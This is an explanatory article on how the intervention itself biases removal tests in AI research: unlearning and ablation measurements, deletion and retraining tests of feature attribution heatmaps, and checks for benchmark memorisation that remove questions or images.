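# How the intervention itself biases tests of unlearning, ablation and capability removal

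## What does a removal test assume, and how can the removal mislead it?

A removal test takes something away from an AI model and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers may remove a sentence from the prompt, a component of the network, a step in the model's written reasoning, or knowledge the model learned in training. They use these tests to find out what a model relies on to answer, and to check whether dangerous or private knowledge is gone. In each case, they remove X, observe behaviour Y, and draw a conclusion about X.

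Removal tests are used to make two different inferences. A researcher who switches off an internal component assumes the removal worked and asks whether the behaviour needed the component. A researcher who has trained a model to forget virology assumes that answering virology questions needs knowledge of virology, and asks whether the removal worked. Both inferences are sound only if the intervention removed what the researcher wanted to remove and otherwise left the model as it was. Real interventions rarely do this. They damage unrelated abilities, put the model in states that did not occur in training, or leak a hint about the answer, so some of the change in behaviour comes from the procedure rather than from the intended removal.

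### The basic terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. When the model processes a text, it computes further numbers, called activations, layer by layer on the way to its output. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, so its effects last, whereas an edit to the activations lasts only for the run in which the researcher makes it.

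Ablation replaces the output of a model's internal component with an uninformative value, commonly zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated input. The component might be a neuron, a layer, or an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. Researchers usually measure a component's importance as the difference between the model's performance with and without it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) sets out this calculation formally.

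Unlearning is further training or editing that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) define the standard terms in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. The forget set is the data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Unlearning turns the base model into the unlearned model. A reference model (their "retain model") is a comparable model trained without the forget set.

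The reference model shows what true absence looks like, and its score need not be zero. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a model that never saw the forget set may still produce partly correct answers, while a model that refuses every question scores zero and resembles the reference less. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is approximately indistinguishable from retraining without the forget set. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely, sometimes unavoidably. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact or a capability may derive from training records that nobody can identify, so there is no exact forget set to leave out.

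### One measurement, several causes

A removal test produces a single number, the change in some score. That number mixes at least three contributions:

observed change ≈ effect of losing the target + side effects + effect of cues

A side effect is any change in behaviour that the intervention causes other than through the loss of the target. A cue is information about the right answer, or about being tested, that the intervention itself supplies. The effect of a cue is also a side effect, but it has a separate term because it tends to raise a test score, whereas damage lowers it. The two can therefore cancel and leave a result that looks clean. The equation is approximate because the terms can interact, which matters when subtracting one from another.

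Side effects can account for most of the damage measured when a component is removed. Overwriting a component's output deletes information, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that loss. But later layers also process the replacement value, which may lead them to treat the input as a different one, or may clash with other signals in a way that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call the harm caused by the replacement value "spoofing". To measure it, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. That constant carries no information about the input, so any additional damage from another uninformative value cannot come from lost information. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that it has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the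 loss under replacement with zero, so most of what zero ablation measured there was a side effect.

A component may also share a pathway with other parts of the network, so that ablation closes the pathway along with it. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes this in models that label the items of a sequence. Where the shared pathway existed, ablating a component and retraining the model without it gave answers that differed by roughly an order of magnitude. (Retraining has its own catch, because it shows what a model can learn to do without, and the trained model at hand may still be using the component.)

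Unlearning has the same problem. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) defines "collateral forgetting" as damage to examples outside the forget set that retraining would have preserved. It derives that, for linear and logistic regression, this damage concentrates on examples close to the forget set.

### The two wrong verdicts

The extra terms can lead a researcher to conclude that the removed component mattered, or in an unlearning study that the knowledge is gone, when the intervention merely broke something else. For example, if fine-tuning has left a model unable to handle multiple-choice questions, it will fail a multiple-choice exam on virology or any other subject. Its low virology score is then very little evidence that it has lost its knowledge of virology.

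The opposite mistake is to conclude that what was removed did not matter, or is still there, when the intervention supplied a cue or the model compensated. Cues are a particular danger in recovery tests, which try to bring removed knowledge back, often by fine-tuning the unlearned model a little and testing it again. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions about some of the invented authors in a benchmark written after the model's release. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, who could not have been in its original training data. If Phi-1.5 had been an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

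Compensation makes the loss of a component look less damaging. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier findings of late-layer neurons that normally counteract a particular attention head. Ablating the head weakens this counteraction, so the output changes less than the head's own contribution would suggest. In the decomposition, compensation belongs in the first term because it is how the rest of the model responds to the loss.

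A small change can also mean that the intervention never removed the target. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) examined a common procedure: researchers train a probe (a simple classifier that reads some quantity off the activations), delete the direction in activation space that the probe found, and measure the effect on task accuracy. Jiang then trained a new probe on the altered activations, and it read the quantity as accurately as the original probe had in every case tested. Because the quantity was still readable, a drop in task accuracy, whether large or negligible, could not show whether the model needed it.

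Someone deciding whether to release a model should worry more about a test wrongly showing that a capability is gone. A developer of unlearning methods has more to lose from a test wrongly showing that the capability remains, since this could lead people to reject a method that works. Feng and colleagues conclude that current evaluations may "both overstate and understate unlearning success", so it isn't safe to correct every result in the same direction.

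### Subtracting a sham

A sham intervention can estimate side effects by applying the same procedure at the same strength to an irrelevant target. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly, and 30% after unlearning virology. The researcher then applies the same procedure to the original model, with the same number of examples and training steps, to unlearn medieval history. This second model scores 55% on the virology questions. By this estimate, side effects account for 15 of the 40 points lost after unlearning virology, leaving 25 that they don't explain.

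Those 25 points still don't measure only the loss of virology knowledge. Training on virology questions in the real procedure might also have taught the model which style of answer option tends to be correct. If that added 10 points to its virology score, and the history sham did not contain the same cue, the loss of virology knowledge would be 35 points, with 10 of them masked.

For ablation, the usual sham is to remove other components, chosen at random but matched in number or position. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, picked the five attention heads that seemed most important for a copying task, measured them again on fresh data, and compared them with 1,000 random draws of matched heads. The chosen heads had a clearly larger effect, which is decent evidence that it mattered which heads were removed. But *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid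 Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that in one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing layers of a chosen type damaged text prediction less on average than removing the same number of random layers. Some of the random draws had included critical early layers. A sham that removes something vital will overstate the side effects of ablation.

Biologists faced these problems long before anyone ablated a neural network. In sham surgery, an animal or patient goes through the anaesthetic, the incision and the aftercare but not the step under study. A difference between the sham group and the treated group then points to that step. The sham operation can itself cause inflammation and temporary deficits, among other effects. *Disentangling the Effects of Craniotomy and Traumatic Brain Injury in Experimental Models* (Gribovskaya, Adzhemian and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends adding an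 untouched group, which gives the same layout as the 70, 55 and 30 above. A sham can also miss a side effect completely, as *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) shows. Rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and then had their motor cortex injected with muscimol, a drug that briefly silences neurons. Their performance collapsed, as if the skill depended on that area. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still do the task five to ten days later, with no practice in between. Zebra finches showed the same pattern. Silencing a small area called Nif severely disrupted their song, while birds with a permanent Nif lesion sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. Recordings showed that the sudden loss of input from Nif had disrupted HVC, a downstream area essential to song,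 which recovered over the following days. Injecting saline into Nif, or the drug a fraction of a millimetre above it, left the song intact, so a researcher who subtracted the effect of those shams would have wrongly attributed the whole deficit to the loss of Nif's own function.

The saline injections ruled out harm from the needle, but they could not reproduce a disturbance that only silencing Nif would cause. An unlearning sham may have a similar gap. If collateral forgetting concentrates near the forget set, unlearning medieval history as a sham will damage topics close to it but may spare immunology, which unlearning virology would probably damage. A sham topic closer to virology would capture more of that damage, but it would be harder to call irrelevant.

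Subtraction also assumes that the contributions add up, and Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) tested that assumption for painkillers in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*. They gave volunteers painful injections into the jaw muscle, with or without the anaesthetic lidocaine, and separately varied whether the volunteers believed they were getting a painkiller. Measured as the area under the pain curve, the effect was about 4,650 for the drug without the belief and 1,626 for the belief without the drug, for a sum of about 6,280. Drug and belief together produced only 5,455. A standard trial, which subtracts the placebo result from the total, would therefore have put the drug's effect at about 3,830 instead of 4,650. The evidence is limited, since 46 people finished the study and the result only just reached statistical significance, but the shortfall was concentrated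 in people with large placebo effects, where one would expect subtraction to go wrong.

In AI tests, the interaction between the procedure and the removal can hide the target's effect or exaggerate it. It can hide the effect when scores are near their floor. Guessing gives 25% on questions with four options, so if the sham alone had lowered the model's score from 70% to 30%, the real removal could hardly have lowered it much further, and the target would have seemed not to matter. Huang encountered an extreme case on an arithmetic task where the model already scored 0.0%, so only a continuous measure could have registered further damage. Redundancy can exaggerate the effect. Suppose a model has two routes to an answer, and the procedure damages the backup route whatever its target. The sham doesn't lower the score, because the main route still works, but the real removal disables both routes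 and the score collapses. Subtracting the sham's effect then attributes the whole collapse to the target, although removing the target without damaging the backup would not have lowered the score.

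## Does hiding part of an input show whether a model relied on it?

The simplest removal test leaves the model untouched and hides part of its input. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" but changes its answer when a researcher covers the dog's head, it seems to have relied on the head. Researchers mostly use such tests to check feature attribution methods, which explain a model's output by scoring how much each pixel or word contributed to it. They usually display the scores for an image as a heatmap. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

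Nobody has the correct scores, so the usual check is a deletion test. The researcher ranks the pixels by score, overwrites the top 10%, then the top 20% and so on, and records how far the classifier's accuracy falls. A steep fall counts in the heatmap's favour. (An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so there a steep rise counts in its favour.)

Hiding part of an image means overwriting it, because an image cannot simply lack a pixel. The replacement is commonly black, the dataset's average colour, a blur or random noise. The classifier processes it along with everything else, so the replacement can itself affect the prediction. This is the input counterpart of Li and Janson's "spoofing", the harm that a replacement value does inside a network.

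### What a classifier makes of black patches

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the filling matters. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, one after another, from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand object classes. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black, because a convolutional network slides filters over a complete grid and cannot skip part of it. Their other model, ViT-S, is a vision transformer, which treats an image as a set of patches, each tagged with its position, so they could leave the removed patches out altogether.

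As the number of black patches grew, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ResNet-50 was responding to the black squares, which do make a photograph look a bit like a crossword. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image gone, most of its new predictions were unrelated in meaning to the old ones. ViT-S kept its predictions through much larger removals, and when it did change, it tended to predict something related, such as a sea slug for the flatworm.

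This left the deletion test unable to distinguish an explanation of ResNet-50 from noise. Jain and colleagues ran the test with four heatmaps: one computed for the model itself, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for the other architecture, and one that was random. All four flipped ResNet-50's predictions at roughly the same rate. On ViT-S, the model's own heatmap flipped predictions fastest and the random one had little effect.

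That comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. But ResNet-50 also improved when Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half the patches blacked out at random. It kept its predictions as more patches were hidden, and the results for the four heatmaps became easier to tell apart. So the main problem was probably that black patches were off-distribution (unlike anything in the model's training), rather than a defect peculiar to convolutional networks.

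Missingness bias is the distortion in a model's predictions caused by hiding part of its input. The standard measure compares how often the model predicts each class on altered and intact inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. The bias can consistently push predictions in one direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. A deletion test would then wrongly count those regions as evidence of a tumour.

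### Retraining on the damaged images

If black patches mislead a model because they are unfamiliar, one remedy is to make them familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had already proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, under the name RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute a heatmap for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
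3. In every image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. Make separate versions of the dataset with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on each version.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test images of the same version. The lower the accuracy, the better the heatmap.

They did this for 18 attribution methods on three image datasets, training five classifiers for each condition. They also ran two controls that use no information about the model. One ranks the pixels at random and serves as the test's sham intervention. The other ranks them with a Sobel filter, a simple formula that picks out edges.

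The random ranking produced the most striking results. ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet images. When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, the original classifier scored 0.5%, while a classifier retrained on such images scored 63.53%. Retraining therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost in the ordinary deletion test, which shows that the remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to classify most of the images.

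Three popular methods did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every fraction: plain gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel), integrated gradients (which add up those responses along a path from a black image to the real one) and guided backpropagation. All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average or compare many noisy heatmaps, clearly beat the random ranking.

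### The retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues conceded that the classifier they scored was not the one the heatmaps explained. This matters most when the input contains redundant evidence. Suppose a classifier recognises ambulances only by a red cross, although every ambulance in the data also has a siren. A correct heatmap marks the cross. When ROAR deletes the cross and retrains, the new classifier learns to use the siren. Accuracy stays high, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recommended removing several different fractions of the input, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. This identifies redundancy in the data but doesn't establish which redundant features the original classifier used.

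An experiment on artificial data in the ROAR paper illustrates the difference between features a model relies on and features that carry information about the label, though the paper interprets it differently. Each example had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, and removed in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the uninformative features were removed. With retraining, it held until all 12 of them, 75% of the total, were gone. The paper counts this as a success for ROAR. But under the formula that generated the data, all 16 features share a random disturbance. A fitted linear model will generally use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that disturbance and subtract it from the other four. So the original model did rely on them, as the test without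 retraining indicated, even though ROAR was right that they carry no information about the label.

Retraining can also create evidence that was not there before. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, offer this as a reason why sensible methods did worse than chance. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, so a procedure that removes the highest scores first leaves those pixels in place. For example, a classifier might distinguish zebras from tigers. In zebra photographs, the stripes are strong evidence for "zebra", so they score high and are removed. In tiger photographs, similar stripes are also evidence for "zebra" over "tiger", so they score below zero and stay. Only tigers have stripes in the altered dataset, so the new classifier learns that stripes mean tiger and does very well,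 which makes the heatmap used to choose the pixels look worthless. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, removal makes such shared features more informative about the class than they were in the original data.

### When the hole has the shape of the object

The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class, even when no object pixels survive. Suppose half the images in a dataset show a disc and half show a square, on a background of random texture, and a perfect heatmap ranks exactly the object's pixels at the top. A researcher deletes all of those pixels and fills the gap with flat grey, which leaves a grey disc or a grey square. A retrained classifier can identify the class from the outline every time. Accuracy then doesn't drop, so ROAR gives the perfect heatmap the worst possible score.

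Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out the general case. Write C for the class, M for the mask (the map of which pixels are gone) and x′ for the image after filling. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows", so I(x′;C|M) is what the filled image adds about the class for someone who already has the mask. The image and the mask together contain a fixed amount of information about the class, and one can add it up in either order, starting with the mask or starting with the image:

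I(M;C) + I(x′;C|M) = I(x′;C) + I(M;C|x′)

Rearranging gives their decomposition:

I(x′;C) = I(x′;C|M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C|x′)

ROAR in effect measures the left side, since the information in the altered images limits the accuracy that any retrained classifier can reach. The link is not exact, because a given amount of information only sets upper and lower bounds on the best accuracy. On the right, I(x′;C|M) is the class information in the surviving pixel values, which is the quantity a tester wants, and I(M;C) is the class information in the mask. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the class information the mask could still add for someone who has already seen the filled image. If the mask is plainly visible in the image, it can add nothing, so the mitigator is zero and the left side includes the full leak, I(M;C).

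In the example of the disc and the square, the class carries one bit of information. With grey filling, the surviving background contains no class information, the mask contains one bit, and the mitigator is zero because the mask is plainly visible. The measured result is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of it leakage. If the researcher instead fills the gap with texture indistinguishable from the background, the mask still contains one bit, but the image no longer reveals the mask, so the mitigator rises to one. The result is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the perfect heatmap is scored correctly.

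Real heatmaps leak almost as much information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for one trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to detect which pixels had been filled with the average colour, and it made almost no errors, so the mitigator was close to zero. Earlier ROAR results had therefore probably measured largely the shape of the masks.

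Rong and colleagues' remedy was a better way to fill in missing pixels, called noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations, which a computer solves for all the missing pixels at once. Adding a little random noise keeps a classifier from recognising filled pixels by their exact smoothness. Their full method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), deletes pixels, fills them in this way and does not retrain the model.

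The test of the new filling was whether different ways of running the evaluation ranked eight attribution methods in the same order. One comparison was between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first. With a fixed colour, one method came out worst when the most relevant pixels went first and best when the least relevant did, and the rank correlation between the two versions was −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. The new filling also raised the correlation between testing with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels went first and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant did. This made retraining nearly redundant, and skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

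Agreement is a weaker standard than correctness, though. Two versions of a test can agree because they share a bias.

### What should stand in for the missing part?

Filling a gap from its surroundings is a rough form of what statisticians call conditional replacement: draw the hidden features from the values they tend to take, given the features still visible. The alternative is marginal replacement, which draws them from the data at large and ignores the visible features. Putting in one fixed value, such as black, is a limiting case of marginal replacement. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey, f is the model, S is the set of visible features, x_S are their values, and X is a random input from the data. The model's average output is then:

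- marginal: E[f(x_S, X_hidden)], with the hidden features drawn independently of x_S
- conditional: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

In general, these methods agree only when the features are independent. Pixels and words are not independent, so the choice of method can determine whether the test finds that the model relied on the hidden part.

Suppose two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with even odds, and a model outputs the first feature. On the input (1, 1), it outputs 1. Marginal replacement hides the first feature by drawing a new value for it without regard to the second. The new value is 0 half the time, so the average output falls to 0.5, which correctly shows that the model uses the first feature. But half of the trials use the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. This model still outputs the first feature there, while a neural network might do anything. Conditional replacement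 avoids the impossible input by drawing a value consistent with the second feature. Since the second feature is 1, the first is set back to 1, the output doesn't change, and the model appears not to need the only feature it reads. Conditional replacement can also make a feature that the model ignores look important. With both features hidden, the average output is 0.5, and revealing only the second raises it to 1.

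Both choices are legitimate. Marginal replacement reflects only what the model computes, but it creates strange inputs. Conditional replacement keeps the inputs realistic, but it also brings in what can be guessed from the data, so a good enough filling partly restores what was deleted. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of existing fillings on image classifiers and found the same tradeoff. Fillings that removed information well pushed images far from the training data, while those that kept images natural left information behind.

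Picard and colleagues also proved that the choice of filling can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model, which behaves predictably off-distribution. Suppose the output is 3 times the first feature plus 1 times the second, and the input is (0.1, 1). Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 0.3 for the first and by 1 for the second, so the best deletion order starts with the second. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead shifts the output by 1.5 on average for the first and by 0.5 for the second, so the best order starts with the first. In general, zero filling favours methods that multiply a feature's weight by its value, including integrated gradients, and noise favours methods that use the weight alone. Insertion tests ranked methods more consistently across fillings, but they don't find this reassuring, because an insertion test starts from an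 image made entirely of filling, and 80% of its score came from images far from the training data.

### Blurring a heatmap improves its score

A more recent criticism of ROAR and ROAD is that both can give a heatmap a better score after it has been blurred, even when the blurring uses neither the model nor the data. Such blurring can't add information about the model. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, rules this out for any processing of a signal that doesn't go back to its source. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) blurred heatmaps in two ways and reran the tests on three image collections. Under ROAR, the blurred maps scored better in 74 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and in 76 of 81 with the other. Under ROAD, the counts were 76 and 78.

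They prove with a small example that a heatmap can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. An image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. The original heatmap marks whichever pixel is important to the model. When it marks the second, ROAR deletes that pixel, and a retrained classifier can still predict the label from the first. If the heatmap is processed so that it always marks the first pixel, ROAR deletes the label from every image and the score is as good as it can be. The heatmap is now the same for every model, and it scores well only because it marks the pixel that predicts the label.

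Some of the gains from blurring could be real improvements. The theorem limits how much information a map contains, not how usable that information is. Blurring removes speckle, and a less speckled map might rank the pixels better with the same information or less. Comparing two rankings that contain no information about any model gives cleaner evidence. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues deleted either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area, and retrained. A classifier can reconstruct a bird much better when the missing pixels are scattered than when they form one large hole. With half the image deleted, accuracy was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% deleted, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%.

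The rectangle result weakens an argument that Hooker and colleagues made for ROAR. They accepted that a heatmap might be good even if accuracy stayed up, but held that a fall in accuracy was a good sign that the heatmap was accurate. The rectangle produces a very large fall without using any information about the model. The result also weakens their choice of sham, which deletes scattered random pixels. This is about the least damaging kind of deletion, so a heatmap with compact blobs can cause a larger fall because of its shape alone. A fairer sham would delete regions of the same size and shape in the wrong places, for instance by applying to each image the mask computed for another image picked at random.

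### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still commonly use deletion and insertion curves, but now take more precautions. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026) scores explanations with both curves but repeats the evaluation with two different fillings, because the results depend on such settings. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD next to the standard curves and adds measures that delete nothing, such as how well the heatmap overlaps the object. Overlap can mislead, however, because a model may rely on the background. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and want authors to report how blurry their heatmaps are, because even before any blurring was applied, a linear fit on blurriness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist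 for authors, which includes stating what they put in place of an absent feature.

Cai and colleagues propose a different test. They keep the top-ranked pixels and delete the rest, so high accuracy counts in the heatmap's favour, and they retrain only the classifier's last layer. This leaves most of the original model in place, which partly answers the complaint that ROAR examines a different model, and it ran about 100 times faster than full retraining. But Hooker and colleagues had tried keeping the top-ranked pixels, with full retraining, and found that it barely separated good methods from bad ones. The outline of the kept region can also reveal the class, as the outline of a hole can, but here the leak raises the heatmap's score. Cai and colleagues cite as partial support for their test that integrated gradients score best in their smaller experiments, as theory leads them to expect.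 However, they filled the deleted pixels with the same reference value that integrated gradients use, and Picard and colleagues showed that this kind of match favours the method in linear models. On one large transformer, integrated gradients did no better than chance.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model itself. They fit a linear adjustment that maps the model's scores on an altered input to its prediction on the intact one. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced missingness bias as much as retraining did. The method takes little computation and works on models that only their developer can retrain. But their measure of bias compares only overall class frequencies. A model that ignored its input and guessed each class at the usual rate would get a perfect score, so a low bias score doesn't establish that the model is making proper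 use of what remains visible. They also found that built-in support for missing data can make the bias worse, as it did on two medical tables with XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree program.

A different approach is to train the model from the start to handle inputs with missing parts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier version for text, which fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model trained by filling in masked words, so that inputs with masked words are normal for it. Performance did not drop on any of 16 datasets. The model being tested is then the same one that is used in practice, and no second classifier is needed to evaluate the heatmap. If the masks in training are random, they contain no information about the class, so the model can't learn to infer the class from their shape. However, the approach works only for someone who can train the model,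 and the conclusions apply to the fine-tuned version.

It also helps to try the test on cases with a known answer. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) made images for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that each contain a handwritten digit that determines the class and a pattern that is the same for every class, one above the other in random order. Gradient heatmaps of ordinary classifiers highlighted both, which looks like a plain error, although a classifier could in principle use the pattern to locate the digit. *F-Fidelity* (2024) takes an existing attribution method and adds increasing amounts of random noise to its output, so the correct ranking of the noisy versions is known in advance. A test that can't recover this ranking is useless, but recovering it shows only that the test detects noise, provided the original method was any good, and not that it can choose between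 two methods that are wrong in different ways.

Unlike part of an image, a word can be deleted without leaving a gap, but the remaining sentence may be one that no person would write, and every later word shifts position. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) runs deletion and insertion on language models in steps of 5% of the text, and records how often the predicted class flips instead of how far its probability moves. This measure ignores small disturbances, but an unnatural sentence can also flip an answer. Retraining may also help less with text than with images. When Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on medical exam questions with words blanked out at random, its missingness bias was still 0.17 on one set of questions and 0.15 on another. The same treatment had brought the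 figure below 0.03 for their image classifiers.

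## Do altered benchmark questions show that a model memorised the answers?

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, so the answers can enter the training data of later models. A model can then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. It can also score well through a shortcut, such as favouring the most formally worded option. Researchers alter the questions to detect either problem. They may remove something the model should need, such as the question itself or an image, and become suspicious if the score stays high. They may also swap the right answer or change the numbers, in which case a drop in the score is suspicious.

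Most alterations also lower performance in unintended ways, and the direction of the resulting bias depends on the test. If a missing image confuses a model, the lower score can hide its use of a shortcut. If new numbers make the arithmetic harder, the lower score looks like evidence of memorising.

### Multiple choice without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions but not the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the right answers.

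To check for memorisation, the researchers restored the question and made the options useless, by leaving them blank, omitting them or printing the right answer four times. Only a model that had stored the correct letter could succeed, and none did much better than the baseline. The check would miss a model that remembered the wording of an answer but not its letter. Such a model could still recognise the answer among the original options.

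Some of the success may come from inferring the missing question rather than from a shortcut. In another experiment, the models first guessed the question from the options and then answered the question they had guessed. Balepur and colleagues examined 43 science questions on which LLaMA-2 had picked the right answer this way and had guessed a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these cases, its guess matched the original question in meaning.

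The result still shows that the benchmark's options contain information about the answer, but not that a model uses this information when it can also read the question. (ROAR, the retraining test for heatmaps, likewise couldn't show whether a model relied on the information in its input.) The models may also have learned the pattern during the test, because each prompt included between 5 and 25 solved examples. Human scores on the options alone would help to interpret the result. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35.6% on medical questions when it saw only the four options, compared with 25% for guessing, and 46.8% on those in medical ethics. Some ethics options proposed things like withholding information from the patient, which a person could also reject without seeing the question.

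### Image questions without the image

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so a researcher can ask about an image without supplying it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 this way on six image and video benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They also described nonexistent images in detail, including the number on a Texas licence plate.

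Those percentages include lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for them with

retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

In its tests of one small model, two benchmarks had similar values before the correction (0.83 and 0.85) and very different ones after it (0.27 and 0.66). In *Mirage*, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question. That is a ratio of 67%. Chance is 20%, so the same correction lowers the ratio to 52%, which is still worrying for a test of medical image reading.

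Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that a model trained on the benchmark's questions can infer many answers from the text alone, but it is weak evidence of how the other models got their answers.

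Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this deleted 74% of MedXpertQA-MM. But if three models guessed independently among five options, the method would still delete 49%, so luck could account for many of the deletions. The method also selects for questions whose wording misleads the models. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with options A to E, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images present, worse than guessing. A low score on the remaining questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can't use images.

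Newer benchmarks vary in how well models score without the images or other media. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with images and 54.3% without. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 tasks with the media removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, which looks like luck rather than a reliable way of answering from the text. Repeating the test is a simple control that single-run comparisons lack.

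Refusals complicate the scores, because a model that sensibly asks for the missing image gets no credit and so appears to have no shortcut for answering without it. Refusals were uncommon in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), where only 9.2% of the answers without images pointed out that something was missing. The 28 models averaged 35.5% with images and 21.0% without.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

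Researchers looking for questions that can be answered from text alone often tell the model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. For the version with a notice, they used the instructions to tell the model that the image had been removed and to ask for its best guess and its reason. Accuracy was lower with the notice on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher without the notice in 23 subjects, higher with it in 5, and tied in 2.

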